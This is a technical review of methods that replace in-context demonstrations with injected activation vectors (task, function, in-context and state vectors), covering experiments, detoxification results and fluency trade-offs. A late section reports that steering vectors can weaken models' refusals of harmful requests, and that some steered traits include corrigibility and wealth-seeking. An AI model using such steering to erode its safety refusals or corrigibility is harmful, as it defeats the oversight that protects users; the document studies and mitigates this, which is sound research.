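# In-context vectors, state vectors and learned task vectors as replacements for demonstrations in prompts

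## How demonstrations work in a prompt, and how a vector can stand in for them

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a large language model to carry out a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, opens with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The model continues with "Yellow", although nothing in the prompt states that the task is to name a colour. The input-output pairs "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" are called demonstrations, and "Corn", the new input that the model has to answer, is the query. A prompt with a few demonstrations is called few-shot, and one with none, such as "Corn →" alone, is called zero-shot. Given only that zero-shot prompt, a model could just as well supply a plural or a Spanish translation.

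Demonstrations make every prompt longer, so the model either processes them again for each query or keeps the results in memory. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to replace demonstrations with vectors (lists of numbers). They run the model on the demonstrations once, take one or more vectors from its internal computation, and insert them into the computation for later queries, whose prompts contain no demonstrations. Whether this can work depends on where in the model the task information ends up.

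### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

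Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and this running sum is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write it for the last token as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. The MLP uses only the current token's activation. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights only to the current token and earlier ones, then adds up transformed versions of their activations in proportion to those weights. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

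In the corn prompt, the last token is the arrow. The apple and the lime can affect the answer only through attention heads, which carry information from the demonstrations into the activations of later tokens and eventually into the arrow's. If the arrow's activation at some middle layer already contains all the task information the remaining layers need, a copy of that activation could replace the demonstrations.

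A key-value cache is the usual way to avoid processing the same demonstrations repeatedly. An attention head computes a key and a value from each token's activation. The key determines how much weight later tokens give to that token, and the value is what they receive from it. Because no token draws on later ones, the demonstrations' keys and values stay the same whatever query follows, so software can store and reuse them. The stored data takes up memory, as Kwon, Choi and Sohn point out in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026).

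### Adding a vector and replacing an activation

Injection means changing an activation while the model runs. Researchers first used it to find out which activations matter for an answer. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

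The same operation can move a task from one prompt to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, cover the two common variants with one formula:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the vector $v$ to the existing activation, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ replaces the activation with $v$. Replacement erases everything the model had computed at that token up to layer $\ell$, but the model still has the query because "Corn" has its own token and activations, which the heads in the layers above can still use.

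Replacing an activation can also be written as adding a vector to it. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) does this by subtracting the zero-shot activation from the one computed with demonstrations. Adding that difference back to the zero-shot activation gives the activation with demonstrations. Replacement and addition stop being equivalent when researchers average the difference over many queries. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) averages it over 256 queries and uses the resulting vector for every query, although it matches none of them exactly.

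### The task vector of Hendel, Geva and Globerson

Drawing on learning theory, Hendel and colleagues asked whether a transformer's computation during ICL splits into an early part $\mathcal{A}$ that compresses the demonstrations $S$ into a vector, $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$, and a later part $f$ that applies the vector to the query $x$. A conventional learning algorithm has this structure. It turns a training set into parameters $\theta$, and a function $f(x;\theta)$ then handles each new input $x$ without the training set. A transformer doing ICL might work differently, because it can access both the demonstrations and the query at every layer. It could, for example, look up the most similar demonstration each time.

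An ordinary run cannot settle this. The arrow's activation in the early layers may depend on the query as well as on the task, and the later layers may go back to the demonstrations. The procedure closes off both routes:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, a stand-in such as "Plum →", so that the vector cannot contain anything about the real query.
2. Copy the activation of the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
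3. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone.
4. At layer $L$ of this second run, replace the arrow's activation with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers finish.

Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the real query instead of using a dummy query, but that performed poorly. To choose the layer $L$, they ran the procedure with different values, measured accuracy on a development set (examples kept apart for such decisions) and kept the value that scored highest. In all the models, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer, whatever the model's size and number of layers.

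The test covered 18 tasks in four groups: manipulating letters and short lists, translating single words, changing word forms, and recalling facts such as capitals. Every answer was a single token. The models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, all with openly available weights. With the task vector, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. Without the vector or demonstrations, they reached only 10–20%.

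The averages cover a good deal of variation. These are some of the accuracies that Hendel and colleagues report for LLaMA 13B:

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to Spanish | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
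| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

On a couple of tasks the vector does slightly better than the demonstrations it came from. On others it does much worse, and the size of the loss does not depend on how hard the task is. GPT-J converts letters to lower case perfectly with demonstrations but scores 0.46 with the vector. Pythia 2.8B's score on English-to-Spanish translation drops from 0.76 to 0.26.

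So a vector can be sufficient when the demonstrations are absent. Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on such a vector when the demonstrations are present. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another task that takes the same kind of input. With demonstrations of "next letter" and no injection, accuracy on that task was 0.92. When they injected the vector for "to upper case" over the same demonstrations, the model wrote the upper-case letter in 0.77 of cases. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it wrote the "-ing" form in 0.95 of cases. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations in these runs, but the model mostly produced the injected task's answer, which suggests that the demonstrations have had most of their effect by layer $L$.

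A third pair, the last item of a list against the first, gave 0.78 for the injected task. This is weaker evidence because LLaMA 13B already names the first item 77% of the time without demonstrations, so erasing the "last item" information might have been enough to bring that answer back. The LLaMA models have no such default for upper case or the "-ing" form, where their zero-shot accuracy is zero.

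For LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors per task, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, so a vector depends more on the task than on the examples chosen to illustrate it. Hendel and colleagues also passed the vectors through the step that turns a final activation into token probabilities. In LLaMA 13B, the French-to-English vector gave high probability to "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same check returned mostly single letters and words like "the".

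They acknowledged that their work covered only simple tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model forms the vector as a linear combination of the demonstrations. If so, there are some tasks the vector could not represent.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues independently developed a related method in the same year. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads that causally affect ICL. To find those heads, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, from which it could hardly infer the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output over prompts with correct demonstrations, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for every head, averaged the results over many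 tasks, and kept the heads with the largest effect (10 of the 448 in GPT-J, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B). If $\mathcal{H}$ is this set and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompts for task $t$, the function vector is $v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{H}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. The set of heads is the same for every task, but the averages differ. In their main tests, they added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers.

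On six tasks this raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Those figures count only the queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Selecting heads made a large difference, since GPT-J reached only 9.5% when Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole activation instead.

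### What later tests made of the 2023 results

These experiments introduced the idea but do not show how well it holds on other models. Da Silva and colleagues retested both methods on up to 36 models and 11 word-pair tasks, trying every layer for each combination of model and task. Task vectors reached 90% of the accuracy that five demonstrations give in only 35% of the combinations. Function vectors reached that level in 20% with default settings, and in 52% after a search over the number of heads and the injection strength. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more.

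Demonstrations also help newer models less, so a vector has less accuracy to recover. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) reports average accuracy over 12 classification benchmarks. Gemma-2-27b-it scored 82.2% zero-shot and 87.9% with demonstrations, a much smaller gap than Hendel and colleagues found. The task vector scored 81.5%, slightly below zero-shot, and the function vector scored 85.0%. Woo and colleagues tested these methods as competitors to their own, but they report following the original papers' settings.

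### Three ways to get a vector

Researchers extract both task vectors and function vectors by running the model on demonstrations and computing the vector from its activations. This requires no training, but they still have to choose the layer and, for function vectors, the attention heads. The quality of the activations limits how good the vector can be.

A researcher can also extract a vector and then learn how much of it to use. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) describes a method that merges the activations from several demonstrations into one "context vector", then injects a linear combination of that vector and the query's own activations. Calibration on examples sets the weights of this combination at each layer.

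The remaining option is to train the vector directly. Yang and colleagues inject a vector $\theta$ into zero-shot prompts and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjust it by gradient descent to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $y$ is the correct answer to query $x$. They train the vector because extracted task vectors are highly sensitive to the injection layer, and because heads for a function vector are usually picked one at a time, which ignores how they interact. Training needs no demonstrations in any prompt, but like fine-tuning it requires labelled answers and gradients computed through the model. If the vector is injected at one layer and one token, training adjusts only as many numbers as a single activation contains.

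## In-context vectors: changing style and toxicity with a direction taken from paired texts

Task vectors and function vectors were developed in experiments where each query had one short correct answer, such as a capital city or a past tense. People also use demonstrations to change how a model writes. A prompt might contain several insulting sentences, each followed by a civil version, and end with a new insulting sentence for the model to rewrite. Many different rewrites would be acceptable, but the model has to keep the new style for the whole sentence rather than only the next token.

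Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced the in-context vector (ICV) in 2023 and used it for tasks such as detoxification (removing abusive language from a text) and changing sentiment. Like a task vector, an ICV comes from the model's own activations and needs no training. It differs in the texts used to produce it and in where it enters the model.

### From paired texts to a vector

The procedure is simple enough that other groups have reimplemented it. The most detailed account comes from Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, who followed Liu and colleagues closely before trying variations:

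1. Collect pairs of texts. The negative text of each pair lacks the wanted property and the positive text has it. Brumley and colleagues began with five pairs.
2. Run the model on each text separately and subtract the negative text's activations from the positive text's. Call the difference for pair $i$ $d_i$.
3. Find the principal direction of these differences, which is roughly the direction in which they are largest. This gives one vector $v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$.
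4. Add the vectors at every layer and every token position $t$ while the model processes a query and writes its answer:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \lambda v_\ell$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. *Implicit In-context Learning* adapted ICVs to text classification and reached an average accuracy of 64.4% with them. It reports that the method stores one vector per layer, or 131,072 numbers for LLaMA 7B, regardless of the number of text pairs used.

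Subtracting one text's vector from the other's removes what the two texts share. If both describe the same bad meal, the subject largely cancels and the difference mostly reflects the change of tone. The difference also includes anything else that changed, such as length or vocabulary. Combining several pairs should bring out the change they have in common.

An ICV shifts every activation, including those of the tokens that the model generates, whereas a task vector replaces only one. The vector added at each layer stays in the residual stream, so the shifts accumulate through the model and make the output sensitive to $\lambda$.

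### A worked example with three differences

Real activations have thousands of numbers. Suppose instead that they had two, one that rises with politeness and one that rises with length. Three pairs of rude and polite sentences give these invented differences:

$$d_1 = (2, 1), \qquad d_2 = (2, 0), \qquad d_3 = (2, -1)$$

Each polite sentence is 2 units more polite than its rude counterpart. One is longer, one is the same length and one is shorter. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$.

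Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction $u$, of length 1, that makes $\sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2$ as large as possible. The politeness direction $(1, 0)$ gives $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$. The length direction $(0, 1)$ gives $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$, and every other direction gives a value between 2 and 12. The principal direction is therefore $(1, 0)$, which has no length component.

This calculation does not centre the differences. Standard PCA first subtracts their mean from each one, which here leaves $(0, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. The politeness component is now zero because it was the same in all three pairs, so the principal direction becomes $(0, 1)$. Adding that vector would make the model's text longer but no more polite.

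Brumley and colleagues refer only to the principal direction of the differences, without saying whether an ICV uses centred differences. According to *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023), the centred and uncentred directions are the same if the centred one is parallel to the mean. That would hold for the differences $(1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, where the pairs vary only in how much politeness they add, but it does not hold for the three differences above.

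Steering software varies in whether it subtracts the mean of all the differences. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for adding vectors to language models, has an option called "Center PCA" that instead subtracts the midpoint of each pair. Each pair then contributes half its difference and the negative of that half. These always average to zero, so whatever the pairs share is kept, and the example again gives $(1, 0)$. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts the mean difference, combines the leading directions, and rescales the result to the length of the mean difference. With a single direction, the example would give a vector of length 2 that still contains no politeness.

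PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign, since $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ fit the differences equally well. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by projecting the positive and negative activations onto the vector and flipping it if the negative activations have the higher average projection. The positive texts average 2 units higher along $(1, 0)$, so that sign is correct, but the two averages are equal along $(0, 1)$, so this method can't determine the sign there.

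### Would the plain average do better?

A simpler choice is the mean difference itself. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is the best single vector if the aim is to move each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner. With $\bar d$ for the mean difference, the average squared distance that remains after adding $v$ splits into two parts:

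$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|d - \bar d\|^2 + \|\bar d - v\|^2$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \bar d$. For the three invented differences, the totals come out as follows:

| Vector added | Total squared distance remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Centred principal direction, $(0, 1)$ | 17 |
| Uncentred principal direction, $(1, 0)$ | 5 |
| Mean difference, $(2, 0)$ | 2 |

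The uncentred direction matches the mean once $\lambda$ is 2. Adding the centred direction leaves the activations further from their targets than adding no vector.

Im and Li also compared the mean difference with the first principal component on a Llama chat model with seven billion parameters, adding each vector at layer 13. Their seven datasets cover traits such as corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and wealth-seeking. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference beat the principal component on all seven datasets, by 90% to 68% on corrigibility and by 62% to 56% on wealth-seeking. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Ratings with the principal component added differed from those with it subtracted by less than half a point on every dataset, and on three datasets the difference was in the wrong direction.

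Im and Li did not test ICVs, so this does not settle the case against ICVs. The two texts in each of their multiple-choice pairs differ only in the answer letter at the end. If the wanted answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the largest variation among the differences may well be between the two letters. Pairs of whole sentences do not have that problem, and an ICV also acts at every layer.

Another of their findings probably applies to in-context vectors too, because it concerns adding a vector to every query, whether or not the query needs it. On corrigibility questions that the model already tended to answer correctly, adding the mean difference cut the average probability of the correct answer by 44 percentage points. The vector moves negative texts towards positive ones, and its construction doesn't account for texts that are already positive.

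### In-context vectors against function vectors

Brumley and colleagues ran the same tests on ICVs and function vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B, and also tested detoxification on Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training. They mention seven tasks but list six. The four precise tasks are to give a word's antonym, give a synonym, capitalise a word's first letter, and name a country's capital. The two behavioural tasks are to detoxify a sentence and to continue a negative review in a positive tone.

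For the precise tasks, an output counted as correct if its first word matched that of the right answer. For the behavioural tasks, the score was the share of outputs that a classifier accepted. The detoxification data paired 1,057 toxic sentences with civil versions written by GPT-4. For sentiment, GPT-4 shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews to 25 words or fewer, then rewrote them as positive reviews.

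The tuning favoured the ICVs. Brumley and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of pairs for each task and reported the best ICV. They added the function vectors at one layer about a third of the way up the model, as Todd and colleagues had, and kept the strength fixed because their attempts to vary it produced incoherent text.

Function vectors still performed best on all four precise tasks, in every prompt format, while ICVs performed best on both behavioural tasks. On sentiment, the function vector made positive continuations rarer than they were with no vector.

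The capitalization results show how much an ICV depends on the format of its pairs:

| Vector | Accuracy | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 3.226 |
| Function vector | 97.1% | 3.255 |
| ICV from plain pairs | 25.9% | 3.229 |
| ICV from question-and-answer pairs | 66.5% | 3.213 |

Generation entropy, which measures how varied the output is, hardly changed here. The plain pairs, which followed Liu and colleagues' method, produced a vector that did nothing useful, although Liu and colleagues had reported that ICVs can capitalise first letters. In the other format, both texts in a pair have the same word after "Q:". After "A:", the negative text has a random string of one to five words, and the positive text has the capitalised word. The two texts then differ mainly in whether the answer is right, and both look like the test prompts. With this format, the ICV more than doubled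 the baseline accuracy but was still about 30 points behind the function vector.

To understand why function vectors work poorly for changing behaviour, Brumley and colleagues looked at the 20 attention heads with the largest causal effect on each task. The heads' combined effect was large for naming capitals, where the function vector worked well, and small for detoxification, where it did poorly. They suggest that a few heads can carry out a precise mapping, whereas a change of tone involves more of the model. A single direction taken from whole activations might capture a broad change but miss the details of a precise function.

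The choice of layers also explains some of the gap. Adding the function vector at a later, middle layer raised its average score on the behavioural tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers raised the score by up to 21.36%. Both changes made it worse on the precise tasks. ICVs, by contrast, became weaker whenever they were added to fewer layers, as Liu and colleagues had also found.

### The price in fluency

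The largest behavioural gains in the study come from an appendix, where Brumley and colleagues used the question-and-answer format for the behavioural tasks as well:

| Task and measure | No vector | Function vector | ICV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification: outputs classed as acceptable | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Detoxification: generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Detoxification: distinct words | 83.2 | 82.1 | 47.4 |
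| Sentiment: outputs classed as positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Sentiment: generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |
| Sentiment: distinct words | 97.2 | 96.9 | 75.8 |

The table's column heading lists Llama 2 7B as the model that produced the detoxification figures, but its caption lists Pythia 6.9B.

Generation entropy comes from counting the two-word and three-word sequences in a text. If $f(g)$ is the share of all two-word sequences that are the sequence $g$, their entropy is

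$$H_2 = -\sum_g f(g) \log_2 f(g)$$

and generation entropy is a weighted average of $H_2$ and the same quantity for three-word sequences. A text with eight different word pairs has $H_2 = 3$. If it alternates between two pairs, $H_2$ is 1, and if it repeats one pair throughout, $H_2$ is 0. A fall from 3.52 to 2.37 therefore means a good deal more repetition.

Some outputs in the appendix were completely incoherent. For one toxic sentence, the model repeatedly produced line breaks and the marker "A:". For another, it kept repeating the phrase "However, the law". But a complaint about a car rental firm led to "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!", which is fluent and positive.

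To keep broken outputs from counting as successes, Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs with an entropy above 2.0. They kept an ICV in the results if at least 60% of its outputs passed this filter. The 96.2% is therefore a share of the graded outputs, and up to 40% of all outputs may have gone ungraded. In that worst case, only about 58% of all outputs would have been both varied enough to grade and acceptable to the classifier, which is below the 67.2% the model scored with no vector. The same calculation for sentiment gives about 52%, still more than double the baseline. The true shares lie between these figures and the published ones.

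The filter matters most for detoxification because a model's output can be classified as safe either when the model has become polite or when it has stopped producing sentences. The classifier estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, and Brumley and colleagues marked an output as unsafe only if that probability exceeded 0.9. They counted everything else as a success, which could include a page of line breaks, since it contains no insults.

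An entropy threshold catches only one kind of failure. Random words would pass because their entropy is high, and a good answer could fail just because it is very short. Neither the threshold nor the classifier checks whether a detoxified sentence keeps its original meaning.

The question-and-answer format is also an odd source of detoxification vectors. For capitalization, it contrasts a wrong answer with a right one. For detoxification, both texts begin with the same toxic sentence, which is followed by a random string in the negative text and a civil rewrite in the positive text. Because the pair never contrasts a toxic answer with a civil one, the resulting vector may partly encode the difference between a full sentence and a few stray words.

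When Brumley and colleagues went back to plain pairs of toxic and civil sentences, fluency improved significantly and the steering effect weakened somewhat. Their main comparison uses this format, and the ICVs still beat the function vectors on both behavioural tasks. The ranking therefore does not depend on disfluent text, though the most impressive percentages may depend on it.

Even then the results were unstable. Two ICVs made from different pairs could have very different effects, even with the same number of pairs and the same strength. The strength at which text became incoherent also varied widely between tasks, so a setting safe for one task could be too weak or too strong for another. Users would have to test both the pairs and the strength for each new task.

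### Natural text and the missing cue

All the vectors for precise tasks came from prompts in a fixed question-and-answer layout. Brumley and colleagues also tested them on natural text, where the query word appears inside an ordinary sentence that the model must continue. Accuracy generally fell, even though scoring was more lenient and counted the right word anywhere in the output. Function vectors stayed well above the baseline on all four tasks. ICVs kept some of their effect on certain tasks but improved on the baseline very little or not at all on others. Brumley and colleagues conclude that ICVs overfit to the layout of their pairs.

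Users normally make the demonstrations in a prompt resemble the query, so they could do the same with the paired texts. The weak transfer would be a bigger problem if one vector had to serve queries in many formats.

In their behavioural tests, Brumley and colleagues also left out the cue "Paraphrase:", which Liu and colleagues had added to each input and which encourages the model to reword it. They wanted to see what the vector does without help from the prompt. Without the cue, the prompt contains no instruction to rewrite the input. The model may answer an insult or continue in the same tone, and it has no reason to respond to a one-star review with praise, which helps to explain the 23.8% baseline for sentiment. Their figures therefore do not contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because the two sets of tests used different prompts.

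The scores also measure how much each vector adds compared with the same model and prompt without a vector, not how close it comes to a prompt full of demonstrations. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither kind of vector can currently replace in-context learning in general.

### Detoxification in 2026

Later detoxification research has mostly moved away from adding a principal direction everywhere. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic paraphrases, as an ICV would, but takes the mean of the activation differences. It computes one such vector for each of a few selected attention heads and adds it only to that head's output. The vector's size depends on a strength setting and on how much the head's activations normally vary in that direction.

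To choose the heads, they estimate how far each one is both necessary and sufficient for toxic text, meaning that toxicity appears when the head's signal is present and disappears when it is absent. Both cases can't be observed for the same text, so they compute a lower bound from recorded activations, after correcting for topic and style, which affect many heads at once. An older method picks the heads whose activations best predict toxicity. Across four models of seven or eight billion parameters and three datasets, the heads chosen by the new method gave the lowest toxicity score in all twelve combinations, though often by a small margin. For LLaMA-3-8B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human rewrites, the average score from an automatic classifier fell from 0.475 to 0.364, compared with 0.379 for the older method.

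Their tests of stronger settings on ParaDetox show the same trade-off that Brumley and colleagues ran into:

| Model and setting | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, no vector | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads, strength 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 72 heads, strength 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, no vector | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads, strength 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
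| Mistral-7B, 18 heads, strength 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Perplexity is high when a text is improbable under the original model, and GPT-4o-mini rates fluency on a three-point scale. Toxicity came close to zero only where the text became unreadable. At moderate strength, the text stayed readable but toxicity fell much less. The change can happen over a small range of strengths, such as between 2 and 5 in Mistral-7B.

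Unlike Brumley and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also used human raters. Two annotators, who did not know which method had produced each text, rated a sample of 60 outputs from LLaMA-3-8B at a moderate setting. Average toxicity was 0.240 without a vector and 0.184 with the causal method, while fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. The drop in toxicity agrees with the automatic scores but confirms them only weakly, because a difference of 0.056 amounts to at most three or four texts in 60 and the annotators disagreed about toxicity in 13% of cases.

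One fixed vector may also be too crude for toxic language, which takes many forms. Wang and colleagues made a new vector for each input from the most similar pairs. On another dataset, this lowered LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8, and the search for similar pairs slows every query.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream. Steering suppresses the most likely continuations, which can make the model repeat itself. To counter this, the method restores each activation to its original length after the addition, limits how far the activation can extend along the steering direction, and penalises repeated text.

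Testing both the addition and the removal of a direction can expose misleading toxicity scores, as an experiment on proteins shows. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) took the mean difference between the activations for toxic and non-toxic proteins and applied it at all layers of ProGen2, a model that generates protein sequences. Adding this toxic direction should have raised the toxicity of the output, but adding it and removing it both greatly reduced measured toxicity. The intervention probably damaged the sequences in both cases, so they no longer registered as toxic.

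The same reversal would be an easy test for text. If adding an ICV and subtracting it both make a model's output look safer, the classifier is probably responding to damage in the output. Im and Li's mean-difference vector passes this kind of test on corrigibility, where accuracy was 90% when they added the vector and 16% when they subtracted it. Brumley and colleagues did not report a reversed ICV.

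It is also possible to detoxify without any pairs or stored vector. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. Their method lets the model write a continuation and sends it to a toxicity scorer. It then repeats this with small random changes to the token vectors. If $X$ stands for the token vectors, $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity of the resulting continuation and $U_i$ for one of $N$ random changes, the estimated direction of rising toxicity is

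$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the changes. A change that raised toxicity pulls $g$ towards itself, and one that lowered it pushes $g$ away. The method moves $X$ a small step against $g$ and stops once the score falls below 0.5, usually within three steps.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested this method on four open models without safety training, generating 20 tokens at a time, and report that it usually gave the best balance of toxicity and fluency among the methods they compared. But it needs a new search for each prompt, so it loses the main advantage of an ICV, which can be computed once and reused. It also depends on its scorer even more than the other methods do, because the search accepts any text that the scorer passes.

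### Effects on refusals

A vector meant for something else can change a chat model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested mean-difference vectors for traits other than refusal, such as openness and sycophancy, on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some vectors made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and others made them refuse more often.

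Earlier research had found a direction in the activations that governs much of a model's refusal behaviour. Vectors pointing partly against that direction weakened refusals, and vectors pointing partly along it strengthened them. A vector's overlap with this direction predicted its effect on refusals better than the meaning of its trait, which was a poor guide. In the setting where the effect was clearest, the overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none of it in the smallest.

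Neither this study nor its follow-up tested ICVs, but both concern vectors made from paired texts in nearly the same way. An ICV is added at every layer, so it could overlap with a refusal direction in more places. Someone who uses an ICV to change a chat model's tone would need to check the model's refusals separately, because style and toxicity scores would not show a change in refusals.

The loss of refusals does seem reducible. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried subtracting the known refusal direction from steering vectors on three models, but this helped only modestly. They then trained a single replacement direction whose removal from the vector restores refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the intended effect and avoiding new refusals of harmless ones. With that direction removed, two of the models refused harmful requests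 more reliably on average than without steering, and the third came within one percentage point of its original level. On average, the vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model.

Refusals of ordinary instructions stayed about as rare as before. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, false refusals rose by about four percentage points at most. In one test without the training limits, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect disappeared, because the model was refusing almost everything. Removing more than one direction did not help much. With two, Li and Kasneci got slightly stronger refusals in the model they tested but lost more than half of the vector's intended effect.

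## State vectors: refining and combining attention outputs from demonstrations

*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returns to ordinary demonstrations, instead of paired texts, and to the last arrow of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues had found their task vector. Task vectors for the same task can perform very differently depending on the demonstrations and the dummy query, so Li and colleagues looked for ways to improve and stabilize the vector without training it. They drew on a theory that compares ICL with gradient descent, the procedure by which neural networks learn from training examples.

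### Attention as a weight update

At the last arrow, an attention head computes a vector $q$ from the arrow's activation and compares it with the key of each token in the prompt. Let $X'$ hold the activations of the demonstration tokens, and $X$ those of the query and the last arrow. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn activations into keys and values. The head's output is

$$a = W_V[X';X]\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K[X';X])^\top q}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

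The head scores each token by multiplying its key by $q$, then divides the score by $\sqrt d$ to keep it in a reasonable range. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

Li and colleagues drop the softmax and the $\sqrt d$, as earlier theorists had done, so that the scores themselves serve as weights. The output then splits into a part for the query and a sum over the demonstration tokens $x'_i$:

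$$a \approx \Big(\underbrace{W_V X (W_K X)^\top}_{W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}} + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\, q$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ depends only on the query and the last arrow, so it is what the head would use in a zero-shot prompt. Each demonstration token adds a matrix, the outer product of its value and key vectors.

Gradient descent produces a sum of the same form. Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong its outputs are. One step of gradient descent on the training inputs $x_i$ changes the weights by

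$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i^\top, \qquad e_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

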